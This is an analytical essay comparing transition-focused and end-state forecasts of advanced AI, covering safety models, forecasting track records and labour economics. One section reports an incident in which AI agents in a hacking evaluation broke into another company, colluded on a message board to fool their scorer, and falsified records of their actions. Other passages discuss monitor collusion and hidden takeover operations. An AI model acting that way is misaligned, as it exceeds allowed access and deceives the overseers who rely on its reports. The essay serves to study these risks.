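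Carlsmith's model compares the most powerful AI a developer has built with the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the first below the second. Safety research raises the safe limit, better evaluation shows where the limit is, and restraint stops developers from crossing it. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on its walls. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it, and the patience to wait until it has gone.

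A waystation is a milestone that makes the rest of the transition easier. Carlsmith's examples include a global pause, AI that can do alignment research, mathematical proof that a system is safe, and accurate computer copies of human brains, which could think quickly while keeping human motives. He understands MIRI's leaders to favour a pause followed by some form of enhanced human intelligence. So even MIRI, which thinks most routes from here end in extinction, prefers a particular route.

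Carlsmith separates how hard the alignment problem is, which nobody can choose, from how well civilisation responds. This distinction helps explain why the dispute about convergence is so hard to settle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the problem is easy, a 50% chance it is moderately hard and a 20% chance it is practically impossible. If a careless civilisation survives only when the problem is easy, and a careful one also survives when it is moderately hard, then better conduct during the transition raises the chance of survival from 30% to 80%. Someone certain that the problem is easy, or certain that it is impossible, would think that conduct during the transition makes no difference to survival, and each could be reasoning correctly from their own assumption.

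Reaching a waystation doesn't guarantee that people can stay there. A pause has to survive competition between countries, and Arnold would expect selection to wear down any arrangement that nobody enforces. Carlsmith's model also mainly covers AIs that escape human control. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a world with perfectly obedient AIs could still drift towards human disempowerment, so it would need other milestones, such as laws that keep governments dependent on their citizens.

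### More than two choices

Leaving out the intermediate states can also distort a decision about whether to build superintelligence at all. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who will all die anyway if medicine doesn't improve. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years, unless the launch kills everyone. If x is the chance that it does, launching raises life expectancy when

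(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Critics call this a false choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. They think people could get large benefits from AI that isn't a single, autonomous, general system, and that such AI could also make people wiser and less likely to take bad gambles. The simple model leaves this out. If narrower AI raised the 40 years to 200, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 86%, and at 700 years it would fall to 50%.

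But this goes too far as a criticism of the whole paper. Bostrom says that the real decision is about timing, and most of his models let people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer when the risk starts high and falls slowly. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

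A simplified version of his timing model shows where the critics are still right. Suppose the launch has a 40% chance of killing everyone, research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. If everyone wants the longest expected life, they should wait seven years. By then the risk is about 19%, and another year of research would save fewer people than the delay would lose. If ordinary medical progress had already halved the yearly death rate, they should wait 13 years and launch at a risk of about 10%.

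Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, and he includes some scenarios in which people live longer without superintelligence. His critics complain that he studies in detail how fast safety research might progress but hardly considers how likely such a breakthrough is.

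## How long the transition lasts and what it can teach

Bostrom's timing model assumes that each year of waiting makes superintelligence safer. Waiting can help only if there are years available to wait and what researchers learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

The length of the transition matters mainly because it limits how often people can correct their mistakes. Suppose a government needs three years to notice a problem, pass a law and find out whether the law works. It could do this ten times in a thirty-year transition, but not even once in six months. In a short transition, nearly everything depends on the laws, security and staff already in place at the start, so an analyst who skips the transition leaves little out. In a long one, people make most of the important decisions during the transition, though they also face the yearly danger for longer, as in the total-risk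 formula.

Extra time doesn't guarantee that people will adapt. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes this point in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). Governments reacted quickly to COVID but have been slow to act on climate change. If the risks of AI turn out to be gradual and politically contested, Barak wouldn't assume that even a deliberate pause would lead to much useful adaptation.

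### Whether there is a middle

The essay on farm animals, which denies that there is any stable middle ground, uses cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) as its main example. Some campaigners expect advanced AI to solve the technical problems, after which the farm lobby will try to block sales, as it does now. The essay argues that this is inconsistent, because an AI that could replace food scientists could also replace campaigners, lobbyists and policy advisers, so there is no reason to expect the politics of 2026 to survive it. Even if AI never surpassed a very able person, the essay would expect nearly everyone to be unemployed.

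The essay borrows Kokotajlo's analogy that if AIs thought and acted a hundred times faster than people, living through five years of their progress would be like living through the history of England from 1520 to 2020.

This is a good argument against changing one part of the world and holding the rest fixed, but a weaker one for a short transition, because an unstable period can last a long time. Britain went more than a century without stability, from the first steam engines to the spread of electricity. The essay calls the remaining time before AGI "probably short", but its author agrees in a reply to a reader that AGI may not come soon and that planning for a world without it has value.

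Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to last for decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. Both sides can find support in the evidence from 2026, partly because they look at different measurements.

### What the 2026 evidence measures

The broadest measure of AI's abilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. According to Clark, it tracks models' scores on more than 40 tests. Combining tests helps because each one becomes less informative as models approach the maximum score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives the example of SWE-Bench, a programming test on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. At scores this high, mistakes in the test itself can hide further progress.

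Clark thinks AI will probably improve much faster than people expect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no other model has led the index for as long as GPT-4 did. The shorter leads since then could reflect faster progress or just more competitors. The index also can't show when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what score AGI would get.

Epoch AI has also looked for things the models do badly. In July it introduced a test of whether AI gets better at a hard task, in this case a complex board game, by attempting it repeatedly. The models struggled, which matters because a new employee who never learned from experience would be of limited use, however good their exam results.

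AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, according to Barak. The result fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where somebody can check the answer.

AI research is often less well defined, and it matters most for how long the transition lasts, because AI that could do it unaided might speed up its own development. AI's ability to do this research is also hard to test. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing evaluations either give agents narrow tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out open-ended research, or submit AI-written papers to peer review, which is overstretched and inconsistent.

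They therefore tried a different test, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had also ignored plain instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be.

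*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a contest to train a small neural network as fast as possible. Earlier models mostly adjusted settings, such as the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas. But every attempt in a contest like this gets a score, which isn't true of attempts at most research questions.

OpenAI's own figures measure effort. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, its research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June agents still did less than people. This doesn't make research four times as fast. Tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of the researchers' time and can hold up everything else. If agents can do a fraction f of the work, and do it s times as fast as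 people, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

| Share of research agents can do | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents almost instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Raising automation from 95% to 99% makes research five times as fast if agents work almost instantly, but only a third faster if they work ten times as fast as people. Two forecasters could therefore agree that agents will soon do 95% of the work and still disagree about whether the rest of the transition will take months or many years. Experiments also need computing power, which the formula leaves out.

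How fast adoption looks depends on what counts as use. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, according to Barak, so the technology has reached individuals quickly. But someone who occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot and someone who has handed most of their job to agents each count as one user, so the figure doesn't show how much work has changed. Deeper uses spread more slowly. Some doctors, for example, use AI but rarely ask it for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

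So the results on capability are compatible with a transition of years, while the slow spread of deeper uses fits better with one of decades. Adoption matters more than capability for wages, which is consistent with the small effects on employment so far. A takeover that began inside an AI company would depend on how capable the company's agents are and how much of its own work it gives them. The transition could be nearly over in that company while most of the economy is still at the beginning.

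### One critical try

Even a long transition might teach the wrong lessons. Yudkowsky has argued for years that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI is able to take over. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he allows that alignment might be possible with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks people will get neither. His example of how long simple improvements can take is a function that neural networks use to process signals. Researchers used a complicated one for decades before somebody found that a very simple one (keep positive numbers, turn negative ones into zero) worked much better. He expects the builders of the first superintelligence to have only alignment's equivalent of the older function.

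In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the problem to space travel. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander so that they could update its software from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They lost contact for good, because they could no longer send the lander a correction. Mars Observer was lost three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had built up during eleven months of weightless flight. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

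Researchers can safely experiment only on AI systems that couldn't take over. A system that could take over is in a different situation and may detect that it is. Yudkowsky compares relying on these experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* splits the concern about first critical tries into two claims. The first, that nobody can learn from a failure that ends human control, is true by definition. The second, that people can't learn enough beforehand from smaller failures, needs evidence. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one try at not being poisoned, but has little reason to worry. The first moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous missions.

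Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs but denies that they will learn enough. Several readers of his post conclude that the dispute is about how much of what people learn will apply to stronger AIs, and that the example of the space probes can't settle it. One of them adds that having a single try doesn't make failure likely, and gives the example of Germany's invasion of France in 1940, which succeeded on its only try. An AI attempting a takeover might also have only one try, although the same reader doubts that defeating the first attempt would prevent later ones.

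Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a moment when one AI could take over alone. People could try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. But they would probably need other AIs to do this, and those AIs might cooperate with the one they were supposed to restrain. He therefore suggests preventing AIs from communicating in ways people can't monitor, at least while the AIs are only somewhat superhuman.

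### Bounded misalignment

Barak is more optimistic about learning from present systems because of how they fail. Today's models cheat, misread instructions and break obvious rules, but their failures are usually related to the task. A model asked to do X may do a bad or dishonest version of X, but it doesn't pretend to do X while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. He calls this "bounded misalignment" and offers it as an impression, without a precise definition. He doesn't think current systems avoid scheming merely because they are too weak, since the model that disproved the distance conjecture could clearly carry out a long plan.

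If Barak is right, AIs can monitor one another. If one monitor misses 30% of serious misbehaviour, three monitors that make independent mistakes would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the monitors secretly cooperated with the system they were watching, a hundred would be no better than one. Bounded misalignment makes such cooperation unlikely, and it also lets developers use their strongest models as monitors instead of relying on weaker ones.

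Barak accepts that scheming could appear in more capable systems, but he expects warning signs if developers keep looking for it throughout training. He also warns that bounded misalignment could cause great harm once AI does important work, especially if the AI helps build its successors. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink from one system to the next, because he thinks it would be an odd coincidence if it stayed exactly constant.

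The total risk depends heavily on whether each new system is more or less likely to cause a catastrophe than the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing one. If that chance grows by a fifth with each new system, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten systems is about 96%. If it shrinks by a fifth each time, the chance is about 37%, and it levels off at about 40% as more systems follow.

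Barak thinks that with enough investment, developers can reduce misalignment without any new discovery. But he notes that misalignment isn't really a single quantity. Models could become more truthful and also better at working together against their instructions. Yudkowsky's worry would still apply even after a long period of improvement, because an AI's behaviour might change only when it became able to win.

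### The break-in at Hugging Face

Barak's essay appeared on 13 July 2026. AI agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over the previous few days, but the public did not yet know about it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up sharing a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Some risked failing their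 own tasks to find things out for the group. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to read. They relied heavily on analysis by AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data omitted some of the activity.

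People who reason from superintelligence had expected something like this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend. *AI 2027* had predicted that training AIs to complete long tasks would give them goals based on succeeding at those tasks. The incident supports this prediction, but it is much weaker evidence for the further claim that a more capable AI would want to get rid of people, since these agents were trying to pass a test.

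Others regard it as an engineering failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic precautions could have prevented it and that talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, also blames inadequate safeguards and objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. This view fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give a program only the access its task requires.

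Both accounts can be right. Better isolation might well have stopped the attack, but the attack still showed what the agents would do without it. The disagreement is about whether isolation will keep working. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that better safeguards won't be enough as models improve, and that developers need to fix the training, which nobody knows how to do.

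The incident is also mixed evidence for Barak's idea. The agents' aims stayed close to the task, as he would expect, because even the attack on another company was a way to get a better score. But separate agents cooperated on a large scale, and some put the group's success ahead of their own, which counts against relying on AIs not to collude. None of this shows that an AI assigned to monitor them would have joined in. The falsified records are a different problem, because even an honest monitor can miss misbehaviour if the record it reads is false. Carlsmith's suggestion about communication looks more important after July, but harder to carry out, since the agents built their message board from a system that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

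Some of the stronger conclusions go beyond the evidence. Buck Shlegeris, an AI control researcher, warns against saying that the incident proves current alignment training doesn't work, because OpenAI may not have applied it to some of the models involved. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes this warning. It also answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who found the outcome fairly reassuring, by saying that a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a mild cough hasn't learned that cancer is mild. The comparison holds if the danger will grow, which is the point in dispute.

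The months before the attack may matter more to Barak's claim about warnings than the attack itself. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that the models increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated with one another during training, and that this was not well hidden. OpenAI therefore had warning signs but didn't respond to them in time. Since then it has worked on training agents to behave better when a task is broken or impossible. That could remove the cause or only the symptom that people noticed, as happens with Karnofsky's company that trains away each incident it finds. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

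The reaction was quick. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused training, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. A short transition would leave time for a response like this, but perhaps not enough to find out whether it worked.

The next warning may be harder to see. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, writes that the agents' communication and selflessness made him much more worried about people losing a conflict with machines. Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She doesn't predict a takeover within the next six months, but she thinks agents will probably be able to run a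 hidden operation inside an AI company by then, and that the operation could grow as the company handed more of its work to AI.

Cotra points out that the July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. Later groups of agents could be better at hiding what they did, and companies could conceal the problem without fixing it, so she isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

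## Which forecasts have been accurate

Cotra came third of 421 people in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, but the Hugging Face attack still surprised her. Yudkowsky and Soares would find her surprise unremarkable, because they think the end state is easier to predict than the events on the way to it. The opposite view is that forecasts deserve trust only for the next year or two. These claims are hard to compare fairly, because many short-range forecasts can already be checked, but hardly any forecasts of end states can.

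### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In 2022, the institute recruited 169 people, some of them experts in one of these fields and others superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

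Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

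An event forecast at 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, so its happening doesn't prove the forecast was a mistake. But if the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. They weren't independent, because all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so this looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

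The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, by a factor of 32 to 60. Adjusting every forecast in the tournament towards faster change would have improved the ones about AI but made the ones about green technology worse.

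Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. These results give little reason to trust short-range forecasters about a technology whose pace might change.

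The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-run views were most credible. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe or any of the other catastrophes, so neither pessimists nor sceptics can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

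### A newer panel, and a more optimistic crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. The experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. The largest share of experts now compare that effect to electricity's. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

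One of the panel's forecasts looked too cautious before the survey had closed. Panelists predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the hours a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about 3.5 hours by December. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel had partly underestimated what AI could already do.

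The contest in which Cotra came third drew a very different group. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most of the 421 entrants worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly.

Forecasters were good at predicting AI test scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They overestimated scores on one programming test and underestimated them on Cybench, the hacking test in SaferAI's risk models, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

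The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Even from the correct figure, the tripling that the more optimistic forecasters expected would have given about $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

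People who expected full automation by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. An example from Epoch AI helps explain why. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree about when AGI will arrive mainly because they disagree about what high test scores mean, so another year of accurate score forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement.

A longer record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous ones. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 didn't. The 48% success rate is hard to judge, because it would be impressive for bold predictions but poor for ones most people already expected. Either way, it gives little support to the view that forecasts are reliable when they look only a year ahead.

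### AI 2027 and its dates

*AI 2027* combines the two approaches by telling a dated story that begins in mid-2025 and ends with superintelligence. Readers can check its early predictions against events before the later ones are due. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They later added a more hopeful ending, in which developers slow down.

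AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2027 they can do all its programming, and by the end of that year they have produced superintelligence. The forecasts behind the story had 2027 as the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later because they gave a lot of probability to the years that followed.

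In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something definite to examine even if it is unlikely. People took AI 2027 seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he published a similar story covering the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

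Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They estimated that AI was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their figure, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and judged the real lead to be two months at most. They described the awkward early agents well. They conceded that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written principles, was already true when they published it.

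The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts makes a more serious criticism, that the figure mostly reflects test scores and data centres. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. This speed-up matters most to the plot, because the sudden jump to superintelligence depends on it.

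Using a single pace also means assuming that the story is right about everything except its speed. If AI research runs into an obstacle that the story leaves out, the early chapters could match events well and the later ones might never happen. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, but it counted one chapter as a miss, the one in which China merges its AI companies into one national project.

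The forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

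Less than three months earlier, their own model had given the 1.7-fold figure a chance of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. So if METR is right, people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years still underestimated what would happen in the next three months. But METR's range is wide, and it wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold.

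Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the new evidence is about the automation of AI research and not about the next step. An AI that is excellent at improving AI might still need years of data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms before it surpassed the people who work there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027, or only when they don't.

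Across these revisions, the forecast dates changed far more than the forecast of where AI is heading. Anyone who thinks AI's direction is easy to predict would expect this, but it is poor evidence that the predicted direction is right, since a forecast can stay the same for years and still be wrong. The dates may never be properly tested either. Since August, the forecasts have described what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow it down and nothing dramatic happens in 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong.

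### Ricardo's forecast

One forecast about machines and work has had two centuries to come true. In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the British Parliament that workers had little to fear from machinery. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026) describes how Ricardo changed his mind. By 1821 he thought that replacing people with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers", and he realised that wages could fall while the economy grew.

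Imas, talking to Patel, says Ricardo was right that machines would take over most of the work people were paid for in his day. But the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job is now close to its highest level ever. According to Imas, Ricardo missed that machine-made goods would become cheap, leaving people with money to spend on services, and that this spending would create new jobs.

Ricardo may have been more accurate about his own lifetime. Krugman notes that economists still debate whether machinery hurt British workers in those years, because the data are poor. If it did, Ricardo's forecast was accurate for a few decades and then wrong for two centuries. He foresaw what machines would be able to do but not what people would do next. That would count against the idea that distant outcomes are easier to predict.

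The recovery is also limited as evidence against full automation. In the same conversation, Trammell points out that nothing has yet been completely automated, if one counts the people who helped make the machines. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, capital receives only about half the income along the whole supply chain. Trammell's forecast is about an economy that doesn't need people, unlike the one Ricardo was wrong about, which still needed them at many points.

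In a similar exchange over Trammell and Patel's essay, Andrew Cote compared forecasts of a future full of robots and space colonies to someone in 1850 predicting that any country without coal would be poor in two hundred years. Hanson replied that people know much more physics now, including the speed of light and the limits on useful energy. His reply is good support for forecasts of what no technology could do. But Ricardo's problem was different, and knowing more physics wouldn't have helped him.

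### Long chains and many routes

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Krier's worry about compounding assumptions in long-range predictions. Krier finds such predictions interesting but rarely solid enough to act on. He calls the problem "some variant of the conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. People make this mistake easily because each added detail makes a story more vivid, though it also gives the story another way to be false.

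As with MIRI's five premises, the probabilities multiply. If a forecast needs eight steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all eight happen is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the forecast is more likely to be false than true.

The usual reply is that more than one chain of steps can lead to the same outcome. If there are three independent chains of eight steps, and each step is 90% likely, the chance that at least one chain holds is just over 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of argument when they say that many paths lead to extinction.

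The reply works only to the extent that the routes are separate. If the three chains share their first four steps, the chance falls to 63%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 66%, because every route depends on those four steps. MIRI's routes to extinction do share steps. In all of them, developers must first fail to give the AI the goals they intended.

Several lines of evidence that point to the same date can mislead in a similar way. In August the AI Futures Project used three measures to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers: how much AI speeds up coding, how long a task it can complete, and how much the leading AI company earns. All three gave nearly the same answer, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But all three fed into the same model, and the same few people chose its inputs. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased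 towards their existing views. By November they had concluded that the model was wrong.

Krier's objection also applies to transition modelling. *AI 2027* has far more steps than MIRI's argument, and a forecast about jobs in 2035 depends on assumptions about technology, adoption, interest rates and politics. Breaking a forecast into many small steps doesn't make it more reliable than one with a few large steps unless somebody can check the steps along the way.

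### What economists expect

It is too early to tell whether the following forecasts are accurate. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 14% chance to the survey's "rapid" scenario for AI progress. Even if it happened, they expected growth of only about 4% a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. The median forecast on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, hosted by the forecasting site Metaculus, is for American employment to rise by 1% by 2027 and then fall to 4% below today's level by 2035.

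Averages like these hide a lot of disagreement. In June 2026 the economists Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh compared economists' labour-market forecasts and, according to Imas, found disagreement "in every single direction". Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* describes the main division, which is again between people who expect AI to improve itself and people who expect organisations to adopt it slowly.

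Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome and the price gives a combined forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much better than individuals' forecasts, which supports combining them. But the median also missed the progress in AI, which suggests that combining forecasts has limits. Markets are better suited to forecasting next year's unemployment rate than an end state, because few people want to tie up money for thirty years and nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction.

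### Working backwards

Imas thinks that individual economists' forecasts, including his own, aren't very useful. To reason about extreme outcomes, he instead suggests assuming that one has happened, for example that the labour share has fallen to zero, then working out what must have been true for it to happen and collecting data on that. He suggests doing the same for the opposite outcome, in which the labour share stays where it is. Like a fault tree, this method starts from the result, but its purpose is to find out what to measure.

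One condition for a high labour share, which Trammell examined, is that people will pay extra for a human to do the work. Imas and his colleagues tested this with art prints that people could buy with their own money. People offered much more for a unique print by a human artist than for a unique print by AI. When they learned there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, but their offers for the AI print didn't change. Imas concludes that buyers had been paying for a connection with the artist. One experiment with prints can't show how people feel about doctors or tutors, though researchers could similarly ask patients what they would pay to hear a diagnosis from a person. Imas says that economists have almost no data of this kind, and that the main American database of what each job involves is outdated and of poor quality.

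Working backwards can also make a frightening story easier to examine. In a widely shared scenario by the firm Citrini Research, AI causes a recession because people who lose their jobs stop spending. Readers mostly argued about whether this would happen, but one could instead ask what such a recession requires. The money companies save on wages goes to their owners, to customers through lower prices, or to whoever builds the data centres. Total spending falls only if these people spend less of it than the workers would have.

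Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers lose $500 billion a year and cut their spending by $475 billion. If the people who gain that money spend or invest $300 billion of it, total spending falls by $175 billion. That is about 0.6% of a $30 trillion economy, which is noticeable but much smaller than the fall in a severe recession. A severe recession would require job losses several times larger, or a first fall in spending that caused further layoffs before the government or the central bank responded. If the people who gain the money invest all of it in new data centres, total spending rises.

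Economists could start measuring most of this now: how much people in exposed occupations cut their spending when they lose a job, how much of their extra profit companies invest, and how quickly prices fall. They couldn't use these figures to date the recession, but they could see whether the conditions for it were closer to being met. Officials could act on that evidence without first deciding whether to believe the scenario.

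## Where the two approaches recommend different policies

Officials have to choose policies before anyone knows which forecasts are right. This uncertainty matters less for the many policies that people on both sides support, though for different reasons. Other policies make sense mainly under one approach, and on a few questions the two approaches lead to opposite recommendations.

| | Examples |
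|---|---|
| Both approaches support | Outside audits of AI developers, alignment research, better cyber defences |
| Mainly one approach supports | Wage insurance for displaced workers (transition); a halt to large training runs (end state) |
| The approaches give opposite advice | How heavily to tax capital; how widely to share powerful models |

In his Windows on Theory essay, Boaz Barak worked backwards, as Imas recommends. He assumed that AI had turned out very badly within a decade or so, described several ways this could have happened, and looked for measures that would help against most of them. His list includes alignment research, stronger cyber defences, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and laws to stop officials from using AI to spy on people or seize power.

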